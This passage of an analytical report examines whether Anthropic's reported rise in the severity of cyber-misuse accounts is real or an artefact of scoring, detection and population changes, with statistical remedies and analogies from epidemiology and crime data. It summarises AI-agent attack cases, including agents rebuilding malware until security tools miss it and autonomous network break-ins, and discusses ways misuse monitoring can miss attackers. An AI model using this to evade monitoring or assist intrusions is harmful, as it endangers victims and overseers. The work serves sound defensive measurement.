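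A much smaller change in the catch ratio would explain the remaining rise within each of the invented company's user groups. The medium-or-higher rate rose from 55% to 61.25% among agentic users, a 29% increase in the odds, and from 30% to 35% among chat users, a 26% increase. A rise of 26% to 29% in the catch ratio would therefore be enough.

### When better detection lowers the share

In another invented example, 1,000 accounts misuse a model, 400 of them serious and 600 minor. The company catches half of the serious accounts (200) and a fifth of the minor ones (120), so the medium-or-higher share of caught accounts is 62.5%. It then introduces a classifier that is good at spotting amateurs, and catches 60% of the serious accounts (240) and 50% of the minor ones (300). The share drops to 44%.

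Detection improved for both kinds of account, but more for minor ones, so the serious share of caught accounts fell. If 100 of the minor attackers had become serious at the same time, the company would have caught 300 serious accounts and 250 minor ones, a serious share of 54.5%. The measured share would still have fallen by 8 points, even though the true share had risen by 10.

Perfect detection has a catch ratio of 1, because it catches serious accounts and other accounts at the same rate. A company that starts out much better at catching serious accounts will therefore see the serious share of its caught accounts fall if it gets close to catching everyone.

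Faster detection can lower scores too. If a company starts banning attackers on their first day instead of in their second week, it will stop more of them before they reach a victim, so the same attackers will get fewer points for impact. The median stayed at 16 techniques per account, which suggests that Anthropic's records did not become much shorter.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans for any reason in each half-year. The series starts with *Platform Security* (Anthropic, 2025), which reports 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. Later reports, titled *System Trust and Reporting*, give 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

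| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Anthropic's bans doubled in the second half of 2025 and then rose nearly eightfold. It is very unlikely that the number of people breaking the rules grew eightfold in six months, so enforcement almost certainly changed. The appeals are further evidence of a change. Banned users appealed at about the same rate as before but won about three times as often, which suggests that the newer methods made more mistakes or that Anthropic became more willing to reverse its decisions.

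The description of what counts also widened. The reports for 2024 and early 2025 mention only violations of the Usage Policy. Later reports add the consumer and commercial terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. This may explain some of the increase in late 2025, but the last two reports use the same description, so the eightfold jump between them needs another explanation. Anthropic may have begun to enforce one of the added policies much more strictly.

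These ban counts can't go straight into the selection formula for the 832 cyber accounts. Those accounts are a tiny and unusual part of the total, since the second half of 2025 alone had more than 1,700 times as many bans, and most of the other bans may have nothing to do with hacking. The period with the large jump in bans overlaps with only the last few months of the study. Ban counts also grow with the number of users, so they don't measure the chance of getting caught. The formula needs that chance for serious cyber accounts relative to minor ones, and a company could ban eight times as many people without changing that ratio.

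### The "enough detail" rule

Anthropic's requirement of enough detail to map an account onto ATT&CK acts as a second filter after the ban, so the catch ratio is the product of two fractions:

$$\frac{c_s}{c_m} = \frac{\text{chance of a ban if serious}}{\text{chance of a ban if minor}} \times \frac{\text{chance of enough detail if serious}}{\text{chance of enough detail if minor}}.$$

The detail in the last fraction is about accounts the company has already banned. If each fraction rose by 60%, their product would be 2.56 times as large, so two moderate changes could explain the whole published increase.

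The second filter probably favours serious accounts. Someone who spends three weeks inside a company's network leaves a long record, while someone banned within hours of asking for a phishing kit leaves very little. Investigators also have more reason to write up the first case. But the filter's effect could have changed in either direction during the year. If investigators concentrated on large cases, fewer minor accounts would have qualified, and the share of serious ones would have risen. If the tools for writing summaries improved, thin records that once failed the filter might have passed, and that share would have fallen. Blocking requests in real time could also remove serious accounts from the data, since an attacker stopped at the first request may never leave enough detail to qualify.

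Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how many cyber bans it made in each half and how many of them it left out. It could also grade a random sample of the excluded accounts, even roughly.

### Sepsis, autism and recorded crime

US hospitals put codes for each patient's conditions on their bills. Those codes indicated that sepsis (organ failure set off by an infection) was becoming much more common and less deadly. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, using the clinical records of 7.8 million hospital stays between 2009 and 2014. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the records showed a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital) and a sign of organ failure, regardless of the billing codes.

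Sepsis rose 10.3% a year when counted by codes, or more than 60% over the five years. It rose 0.6% a year when counted by the fixed clinical criteria, which could be chance. The proportion of patients meeting the criteria who had an explicit sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. That increase of about a fifth is too small to explain the whole rise in codes, so hospitals had probably also begun to code milder cases that the criteria leave out. The death rate fell 7.0% a year among patients with a code and 3.3% a year among those who met the criteria, which is consistent with hospitals coding more mild cases, since these would lower the death rate among coded patients.

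Doctors measure blood lactate to judge how ill a patient is. A high level is a sign of sepsis, but doctors were ordering the test more and more often. Before seeing their results, Rhee and colleagues decided to leave lactate out of the trend. When they put it back, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year. A fixed rule is therefore not enough to make a trend reliable if one of its criteria depends on how hard people look. The same would apply to a misuse score that gives points for evidence investigators have to go and find.

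Doctors read 510 randomly selected records without knowing how the clinical criteria or the explicit codes had classified them. They found that the criteria caught about 70% of true cases and the codes about 32%. Although the criteria missed about 30% of cases, they were still useful for measuring a trend because, as far as anyone can tell, they missed a similar proportion each year.

Records can also hide an increase. According to *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, sepsis rose 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018 when measured by clinical criteria, but appeared to fall by 2.9% and 4.0% a year under two methods based on medical codes.

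Science News' *Increase in Denmark’s autism diagnoses caused by reporting changes* describes a fivefold rise in autism diagnoses among Danish children born from 1980 onwards, until 1% of those born in the early 1990s had a diagnosis by age 20. Denmark changed its diagnostic criteria in 1994, and in 1995 its health register began to include outpatients. The register had previously counted only people admitted to hospital, according to Live Science's *Autism's Rise*. The new criteria resemble scoring drift, and the inclusion of outpatients is a pure detection change.

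Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015), in *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, followed all 677,915 children born in Denmark between 1980 and 1991 until the end of 2011. They modelled the rate at which children received a diagnosis and let that rate change on the dates of the two reforms. The new criteria alone could explain 33% of the increase (95% interval 0% to 70%), the inclusion of outpatients alone 42% (14% to 69%), and both together 60% (33% to 87%). The separate figures add up to more than 60% because the reforms came only a year apart, so the estimate for each includes some of the other's effect. The remaining 40% isn't necessarily a real increase either, since parents and doctors may also have become more aware of autism.

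A misuse team could copy this method by recording the date of every change to its detectors and looking for jumps in the share just afterwards. It would need a lot of data. Anthropic's study has about 69 accounts a month, so a jump of less than about 17 percentage points from one month to the next could be chance.

Crime statistics have a second source that doesn't depend on the police. *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), reports that the police recorded 5.2 million crimes in the year to March 2026, up from 3.6 million in the year to March 2015. Both figures exclude fraud and computer misuse. The second source is the ONS's own survey, in which interviewers ask people whether they have been victims. The survey's estimate of violence fell by 33% over the last ten years, from 1.5 million incidents to 989,000.

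Much of the contradiction comes from how the police record crime. Their inspectorate, HMICFRS, samples reports from the public and checks whether officers recorded the crimes in them. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* estimates that forces recorded 80.5% of reported crimes in 2014 and 94.8% in 2023–25. For violent crime, the figure rose from 66.9% to 93.6%. Because recording improved most for violence, violent crime would have made up a larger share of recorded crime even if crime itself had not changed. If violence was a quarter of reported crime in both periods, its share of recorded crime would have risen from about 21% to 25%.

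The change could be quick. The National Police Chiefs' Council found that calls about violent crime rose by 1% between 2013/14 and 2014/15, while recorded violence rose by 23%.

OSR's *What we found*, a review by Britain's statistics regulator, warns that the 2023–25 audits can't be compared with earlier ones because the counting rules changed in 2023. The last figure comparable with earlier audits is 92.4%, for 2021–22. An improvement from 80.5% to 92.4% would raise recorded crime by about 15%, well short of the actual 44% rise. The rest must come from other changes in the rules, more reporting by victims, new offences, or real increases in crimes that the survey doesn't cover, such as shoplifting. A clarification of the rules in April 2025 contributed to a 91% rise in recorded robberies of businesses within a year.

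Such changes can affect the survey too. Its estimate of the share of people who experienced anti-social behaviour rose from 35.5% to 40.9%, and the ONS says that new wording inflated the latest figure.

### Keeping detection the same

The simplest remedy is to track one detection method over time. A company that has used the same classifier all year without changing it can compare only the accounts that classifier flagged. This assumes that attackers haven't learned to avoid the classifier and that newer tools don't catch accounts before it does. To account for accounts that newer tools catch first, the company should record every detector that flagged an account, not just the one that led to the ban.

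Anthropic already publishes figures by detection route for child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for such material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against fingerprints of known images and 2,018 from a classifier that recognises new ones. A year earlier, when Anthropic described using only matching, it reported 613 pieces of content. The classifier therefore accounts for little of the growth, because matching alone grew about twentyfold, though this comparison is rough since a report may not correspond to one piece of content. More users, more uploads or wider use of matching could explain the increase. For the cyber accounts, a useful first check would be to calculate the medium-or-higher share in each half separately for accounts found by automated safeguards and those found by the Threat Intelligence team.

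A company can learn more by running its old detectors on new traffic. Suppose the invented company does this for the late half and finds that its early detectors would have caught 310 of the 400 late accounts.

| | Accounts | Medium or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Early half | 400 | 170 (42.5%) |
| Late half, old detectors would have caught | 310 | 155 (50%) |
| Late half, only new detectors caught | 90 | 69 (77%) |
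| Late half, all | 400 | 224 (56%) |

With detection held fixed, the share of accounts scoring medium or higher rises from 42.5% to 50%, so the new detectors account for 6.0 of the 13.5 points. Among the 310 accounts, 54.8% of agentic users (136 of 248) and 30.6% of chat users (19 of 62) score medium or higher, almost the same rates as in the early half. The company can now divide its original rise as follows.

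| Source of the rise | Points |
|---|---|
| Scoring drift | 9.0 |
| New detectors | 6.0 |
| Shift towards agentic tools | 7.4 |
| Change within each group of users | 0.1 |
| Total | 22.5 |

The 5.8 points that had looked like attackers becoming more dangerous came from the detectors. The margin of error on the last row is still nearly 8 points either way, so the company can't rule out a real increase or decrease.

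Old detectors miss more as time passes. They may not be able to read the logs of a product that didn't exist when the company built them, and they will miss attackers who have learned to evade them. If the new detectors lead to earlier bans, the activity that would have triggered the old ones may never happen. The company also can't reproduce the way its investigators worked last year. Running the new detectors on early traffic avoids some of these problems, but only if the company has kept that traffic.

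### Random audits

HMICFRS can measure how much crime the police fail to record because it looks at reports that officers did nothing about. A misuse team could do the equivalent by examining a random sample of all accounts, including those that no detector flagged. If it did this in both halves, it could estimate $N_s$ and $N_m$ directly, without assuming anything about its detectors.

Misuse is hard to measure by sampling because it is rare. If one account in 10,000 is misusing the model, the company has to examine a million accounts to find 100 offenders. It can reduce the work by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily and then weighting each account according to its chance of selection, but the number of offenders among the remaining accounts stays uncertain. Suppose 20,000 out of 10 million unflagged accounts look mildly suspicious. Experts read 1,000 of these and find 50 offenders,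 which suggests about 1,000 in that group. They also read 1,000 of the other 9.98 million and find none. This shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of those accounts are offenders, so there could still be nearly 30,000 of them.

An AI reviewer could read far more accounts than people can, but it would need to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 innocent accounts, it would produce 10,000 false alarms among 10 million accounts, possibly more than there are real offenders.

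### Capture–recapture

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them, release them and fish again. If a third of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, this reasoning gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimator,

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two catches and $n_{12}$ is the number of individuals in both. People have used the same method to estimate how many faults remain in a piece of software. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts it to disease registries whose diagnostic signals contain errors, which is closer to the position of a company with imperfect detectors.

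A company can use capture-recapture to estimate how many accounts are used for misuse, with a classifier and a team of investigators as the two catches. It can do the calculation separately for serious and minor misuse.

| | Classifier found | Investigators found | Both found | Found in total | Estimated to exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accounts | 120 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Minor accounts | 150 | 30 | 10 | 170 | 450 |

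The company has caught about 78% of the serious accounts and 38% of the minor ones, a catch ratio of about 2. Serious accounts therefore make up 45% of the accounts caught, but an estimated 29% of all serious and minor accounts. Repeating this estimate in each half would show whether the ratio had changed.

The method assumes that the two detectors work independently and that every account of a given kind is equally easy to catch, but both assumptions are doubtful here. If investigators often start from the classifier's alerts, the overlap will be too large, and the company will think it has caught nearly everyone. Accounts that hide well from one detector probably hide well from the other, which has the same effect. Banning creates the opposite error, because investigators can't find an account on Friday if the classifier shut it down on Monday. The overlap is then too small, and the estimated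 total number of such accounts is too high.

The company also has to record which accounts both detectors found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for factories that know only how many defects each inspector found, and notes that knowing which defects both found should make the result more precise.

*Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of registers of rooftop solar panels, applies the same principle. It treats an installation that its detector missed as an error to correct for, not as evidence that the roof has no panels.

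### Bounds

If a company can't do any of this, it can still work out how wrong its figure could be. The economist Charles Manski began developing this approach around 1990. The analyst calculates the highest and lowest answers consistent with the data, then adds assumptions one at a time so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on each one.

Suppose that Anthropic banned 600 cyber accounts in each half (an invented number) and left out 184 of them each time for lack of detail. The share of serious accounts in the early half would be 23% if all the excluded accounts were minor and 54% if all were serious. For the late half, the limits would be 39% and 69.5%. The true change could then be anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 46. The data alone can't show whether the share rose or fell, even though fewer than a third of the accounts are missing.

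If serious accounts were no more common among the excluded accounts than among the included ones in each half, the early share lies between 23% and 33.5% and the late share between 39% and 56.1%, so the share rose by between 5 and 33 points. This assumption alone is enough to show that the share of serious accounts among those banned really rose. It is reasonable but not certain, because careful professionals may leave thin records on purpose.

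An analyst can do the same for accounts that Anthropic never caught, using the selection formula. An analyst who believes the catch ratio at most doubled, and did not fall, can conclude that the real rise was between 5.5 and 22.6 points. One who thinks it could have tripled can't conclude that there was a rise. This turns a vague dispute about "improved detection" into a disagreement over how much the catch ratio changed, which people inside Anthropic are in a good position to estimate.

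### Attackers who move out of view

When a company tightens its safeguards, some attackers will switch to a rival's model or to an open-weight model, which they can download and run on their own machines without anyone monitoring them. If mostly amateurs give up and leave, serious accounts will make up a larger share of those that remain, although there are no more serious attackers than before. That share will fall if mostly professionals leave, but their victims will be no safer. Random audits and capture–recapture don't help to correct for these shifts, because they estimate only the misuse of one company's models.

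Splitting work across accounts distorts the share in a different way. If 100 serious attackers and 100 minor ones have one account each, the share is 50%. If each serious attacker then splits the work among three accounts, and investigators link those accounts and score all of them as serious, the share rises to 75%. It falls to zero if nobody links them and each account looks harmless enough to rate as low. Counting attackers instead of accounts would keep the share at 50%, but the company would need to link accounts through payment details, network addresses or reused code. It would also have to link them equally well in both halves, because a change in linking would be another change in detection.

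Most of these remedies reduce privacy. A random audit means reading the conversations of thousands of innocent people for every attacker it finds, and running new detectors on old traffic requires keeping that traffic. Some customers don't allow either. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic introduced in September 2026 to combine automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. Under zero data retention, a company doesn't store what customers send, so it can't re-examine that traffic later.

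The company could still run its old and new detectors side by side on live traffic and keep only a count of how often each one fired and how often both did. Those counts would show how much the new detectors had added and provide the overlap figure used in capture–recapture, without anyone reading or storing a conversation. To learn which flagged accounts were serious, the company would also have to score them automatically before discarding the content, and it could not check afterward whether the scorer had drifted.

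## Evidence that does not depend on the score

If attackers really became more dangerous in the second half of Anthropic's study, something besides their scores should have changed. The evidence that comes closest to being independent of the scores is the list of techniques Anthropic extracted for each account. Harsher grading can't make that list longer, though the list still depends on which accounts the company caught and how it summarised them.

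### Techniques in the early and late halves

The list changed very little. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and Guru and colleagues write that the most common techniques and the balance between attack stages stayed much the same all year. They do see a "subtle directional shift", including the 8.9% rise in account discovery (listing the users of a system) and the 8.6% fall in phishing.

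It is hard to tell whether shifts of this size are more than noise, because the text doesn't give the underlying rates. Suppose account discovery appeared in 30% of early accounts. If 8.9% is a relative increase, the rate rose to about 33% in late accounts. That 3-point gap could be chance, as could any gap of up to 6 points with 416 accounts in each half. If Guru and colleagues mean percentage points, the rate rose to 39%, an increase that chance would rarely produce.

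The unchanged median is weaker evidence against a real rise than it looks. Across the year, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. If the same relationship held over time, a rise of 0.58 standard deviations in the score would go with a rise of about 0.16 standard deviations (0.27 × 0.58) in the number of techniques. If the standard deviation is 8, that is about one extra technique per account, which a median from 416 accounts could easily fail to show.

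Guru and colleagues argue that the danger lies in how attackers combine techniques, which ATT&CK doesn't record. The espionage campaign that scored 100 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It stood out because an AI agent chained the steps together and made decisions along the way. This is a good reason to think a list of techniques could miss a real change. However, the rise came from accounts moving from low to medium risk, and we can learn little about those accounts from one exceptional campaign.

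### How much lateral movement can explain

Guru and colleagues claim that the growth in risk is concentrated in the most harmful activities, but only 54 accounts used Claude for the first one they name, lateral movement (moving from machine to machine inside a network). Suppose that the halves were equal in size, that all 54 accounts belonged to the late half and scored medium or higher, and that every one of them would otherwise have scored low. Lateral movement would then have added

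$$\frac{54}{416} \approx 13 \text{ of the } 22.6 \text{ points.}$$

That is the most the 54 accounts could have contributed if the two halves are roughly equal in size. Their contribution drops to about 9 points if they took the place of typical early accounts, a third of which were medium or higher anyway. If the late half had fewer than about 240 accounts, the 54 could in principle account for the whole rise.

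The average score gives a tighter limit. Accounts with lateral movement scored 10.5 points higher than the rest, so even if all 54 were in the late half, they would raise that half's average by only about 1.4 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, the published rise implies a shift of about 6 points.

This limit does not apply to other late-stage work. About 187 accounts (22.5%) used Claude to gain higher privileges on a system or in the final stage of an attack, where the attacker does the damage. If all of them had been in the late half, they would have made up 45% of it. Guru and colleagues also name credential dumping (copying stored passwords) and web shells (hidden programs that give remote control of a server), but give no counts for either. Growth in these activities could therefore account for the whole rise, but it would have to be large, which is hard to reconcile with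 a stable balance of attack stages. The claim is probably right about the riskiest accounts but probably doesn't explain the headline figure. Anthropic could check by counting how many accounts used each late-stage technique in each half.

### What each explanation predicts

Evidence from outside the score is useful only where the four explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | Tests of models and trials with people | Break-ins and victims | Timing | Scores of cases that attackers can't affect |
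|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | Newer models help attackers do more | More break-ins or worse ones, perhaps after a delay | Scores rise after attackers get a better model | No change |
| Scoring drift | No particular result | No change | Scores jump when a classifier, AI grader or rule changes | Rise |
| Detection change | No particular result | No change, or fewer if the company stops more attackers | Scores jump, up or down, when a new detector starts | No change |
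| Population mix | No particular result | More only if the newcomers weren't already attacking by other means | Scores move when a product launches or access rules change | No change |

Tests of AI models provide only limited evidence of a real change. Models clearly improved between the two halves, so we would expect test results to rise whichever explanation is right. This improvement makes a real change more plausible, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. It may also cause scoring drift if a company uses its newest model as a grader.

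### Trials of people with and without AI

A randomised trial is the best way to measure uplift, the difference AI makes to what the same person can do. The research organisation RAND ran one for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, within the second half of Anthropic's study. RAND gave AI tools to half of the 157 participants and set everyone hacking challenges, including three attacks to carry out from start to finish (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

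AI's effects on completing a whole attack were mostly not statistically significant. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences could also be due to chance.

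The trial was too small to show that uplift was absent. If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on their completion rate would be about 20 points either way. An 18-point gain would matter a great deal to defenders but would not be statistically significant. The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, with a margin of about 28 points.

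The participants also differed from the attackers Anthropic banned in ways that would reduce the measured uplift. They used AI as a chatbot, while 80% of the banned accounts misused Claude Code. The participants' models dated from August 2025 or earlier. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. Participants had only eight hours, while a determined criminal might spend weeks getting round refusals.

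RAND later gave the same challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 and wrote simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking. The agents solved every challenge, taking less than an hour on each, for less than $20 in total.

This was a test of capability, since it had no novices and no control group. But people without AI had almost never finished the harder challenges in eight hours, so the result is strong indirect evidence that agents can now give an unskilled person a lot of uplift, at least against undefended systems. One model got help from traces that another had left on a target, so the times and costs may be slightly too low.

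Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, near the end of the year Anthropic studied, so few of the late attackers can have used it for long. RAND's two studies together suggest that much of the jump in what novices can do came too late to explain a rise between mid-2025 and the following winter.

Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams using AI agents completed significantly more challenges than 958 human-only teams. Teams registered as one kind or the other, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or motivated to begin with.

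Uplift trials can drift as well. If search engines start to include AI-written answers, the control group gets some AI help, and measured uplift falls even though the models have improved. If later participants have had more practice with AI, measured uplift rises. To measure a trend, researchers would have to compare three groups drawn from the same pool, one without AI, one with an early model and one with a late model. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 30% with the early model to 40% with the late one, they would need about 350 people per group, or more than 1,000 in total, compared with RAND's 157.

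### The same tests on successive models

Capability is easier to track because researchers can give every new model the same tasks. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

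The table gives several estimates of how quickly that length has doubled, and what each would imply over six months, the time between the midpoints of Anthropic's two halves. METR is a research non-profit that runs similar tests on general software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals.

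| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over six months |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times |
| AI Security Institute, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 2.7 times |

The best models could probably handle hacking tasks about twice as long in the late half as in the early half. This is good evidence that attackers had better tools available. It can't be converted into points on a risk score, because attackers may not need to do the longest tasks and may not use the best model.

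*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) tries to close part of this gap between capability and harm. It starts from a baseline with little or no AI and estimates how factors such as the number of attackers and their chance of success would change as AI scores higher on hacking benchmarks. Security experts made the estimates for one scenario, and AI models stood in for experts where many more estimates were needed, so the link from capability to harm still depends on judgement.

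Even a fixed test can stop measuring the same thing. The AI Security Institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. This limit understates what models can do but keeps the results comparable, just as a company might keep an old scorer running to measure a trend. Leaving out any single model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

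However, only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of those, so the tests can barely measure how much better the next model is. Testers then have to write harder tasks, and they can't compare the new scores with the old ones unless they run old models on the new tasks too.

The AI Security Institute has built simulated company networks. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

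Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, so an attacker using the public version would find the task harder. A jump from never to always has the same weakness as the medium-or-higher share. A model that gets stuck just before the last step counts as a complete failure, so a modest improvement can turn every failure into a success. The result is impressive, but it came months after Anthropic's study ended and is not evidence about the rise between the two halves.

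### Break-ins and unpatched software

Figures on actual break-ins come closest to measuring harm, and they include attackers no AI company can see. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. As the gap narrows, company data may miss a larger share of serious misuse, but victims will still notice the attacks.

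Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that exploiting software vulnerabilities became the most common way in, at 31% of the breaches Verizon collected. This fits the idea that AI helps attackers find and use flaws faster.

But defenders also got slower. The median time to install a patch went from 32 to 43 days. The number of vulnerabilities that organisations had to patch from the US government's list of those known to be under attack rose by nearly 50% in 2025. If organisations leave each flaw open for a third longer and there are half as many flaws again, the number open on a typical day roughly doubles:

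$$\frac{43}{32} \times 1.5 \approx 2.0.$$

Attackers with the same skills and tools would then find about twice as many ways in. This estimate treats the median delay as if it were the average. Some of the extra vulnerabilities may be on the list because AI helped attackers exploit them, in which case AI is partly to blame. The breach figures don't distinguish between these causes.

These sources also have measurement problems. The 31% is a share, so it would rise if fewer break-ins began with stolen passwords. The government list can grow because investigators notice more exploitation, even if no more occurs. The organisations that give Verizon data can change from year to year, and one contributor, Tenable, sells vulnerability-management software.

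Verizon's figures therefore neither confirm nor contradict the rise Anthropic reported. They would be more useful if investigators recorded how the attacker used AI in each case, but a victim's logs often look the same whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands.

### Reports from Google and Anthropic

Google's threat researchers report a trend in the same direction without using Anthropic's score. In *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Townsend (2026) summarises their September report as showing that criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks. By November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move from basic prompting to systems in which several AI agents work autonomously.

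The agreement is some evidence of a real change, since retraining a classifier at Anthropic can't change what Google sees. But the two companies aren't fully independent observers, because both have been looking harder for AI agents since the 2025 espionage campaign and both have better tools for finding them. Google also has a commercial interest in the findings, which *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents together with the company's own AI defence service. Google's reports describe what attackers do but don't measure uplift or count victims, and these two came out after Anthropic's study period.

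Anthropic's September 2026 case studies illustrate what attackers can now achieve. A Russian-speaking espionage group ran agents that checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software provider, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

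The cases in Anthropic's report are strong evidence of what is possible but not of how often it happens, since Anthropic writes that they "aren't typical misuse". Its finding that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations in the report also doesn't show how common such operations are, because they are more notable and so more likely to be included.

Comparing one year's most notable cases with the next year's would be misleading even if the company chose them perfectly. If the danger posed by accounts follows the same bell curve every year, the worst of 100 accounts will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst of 1,000 will be 3.2. A company that investigates ten times as many accounts will therefore publish worse cases, even though attackers are no more dangerous overall.

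Case studies can still refute a claim that something can't happen. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an inexperienced attacker who used AI agents to breach 14 companies. The case shows that a novice can do this, but it could have happened whether the medium-or-higher share was rising or falling.

Anthropic tried to judge uplift in these cases. It had no similar attacker without AI to compare against, so the judgement relies on what investigators think each operation would once have required. Their opinion deserves weight because they know a lot about such operations, but it can drift like any other grader's.

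### Timing tests around model releases

If better models made attackers more dangerous, scores should rise soon after each release and stay fairly flat between releases. A gradual improvement in attackers' own skills would produce a steadier rise. An analyst can compare the medium-or-higher share shortly before and after each release, using the date of the activity rather than the date of the ban, which may come weeks later.

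Anthropic's study is rather small for comparing the months before and after a model release. Averaging the change over four releases would cut the margin of error on a month-to-month change from about 17 points to about 8. The releases also came close together (Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026), so some of the months after one release are also months before the next.

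An analyst should run the same calculation on dates with no release. If jumps of similar size appear around those dates too, the jump after a release is weak evidence that the release had an effect. If releases do cause the jumps, a release that greatly improved results on fixed hacking tests should raise scores more than one that barely improved them.

The bigger problem is that a company changes many things when it releases a model. In the same week, it may switch its AI grader to the new model, retrain its classifiers and launch a product that attracts different users. All four explanations then predict a jump on the same date.

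Safeguards released with the model make the result even harder to interpret, because they can lower scores by blocking requests or raise them by prompting users to try to get around them. If the share stays flat after a release, the effects of a more dangerous model and a better safeguard may have cancelled out. None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the company attributes this partly to those models' safeguards.

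Attackers who keep using the old model are a useful comparison. Suppose another invented company bans 300 accounts for cyber misuse in the month before it releases a new model and 300 in the month after.

| | Accounts | Medium or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Month before, old model | 300 | 100 (33%) |
| Month after, new model | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Month after, old model | 100 | 48 (48%) |

The share rose by 16 points overall, but most of that rise probably has a cause other than the new model, such as a stricter scorer. Among accounts that never used the new model, the share still rose by almost 15 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

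Even this comparison can fail when safeguards come with the release. If the new model blocks serious attackers and they go back to the old one, old-model accounts will look more dangerous because serious attackers make up a larger share of them. The company could check which accounts active before the release switched models. It could also avoid much of the confusion by releasing the model first and changing its grader and classifiers a month later. If it can't delay a safeguard, it can run the old scorer alongside the new one and use only the old scorer for the trend.

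### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause can't have had any effect, so any difference must come from something else. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one to study flu vaccination among older Americans. Before the flu season began, vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die than unvaccinated people. The vaccine couldn't have caused that difference because the virus wasn't circulating yet, so the vaccinated people must have been healthier to start with.

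A negative control for misuse scores is a score that should stay the same if only the attackers changed. The cleanest example is the new score a company gets when it rescores an old case, because attackers' current behavior can't alter an old record. However, rescoring old cases tests only the scoring, and only on old kinds of attack.

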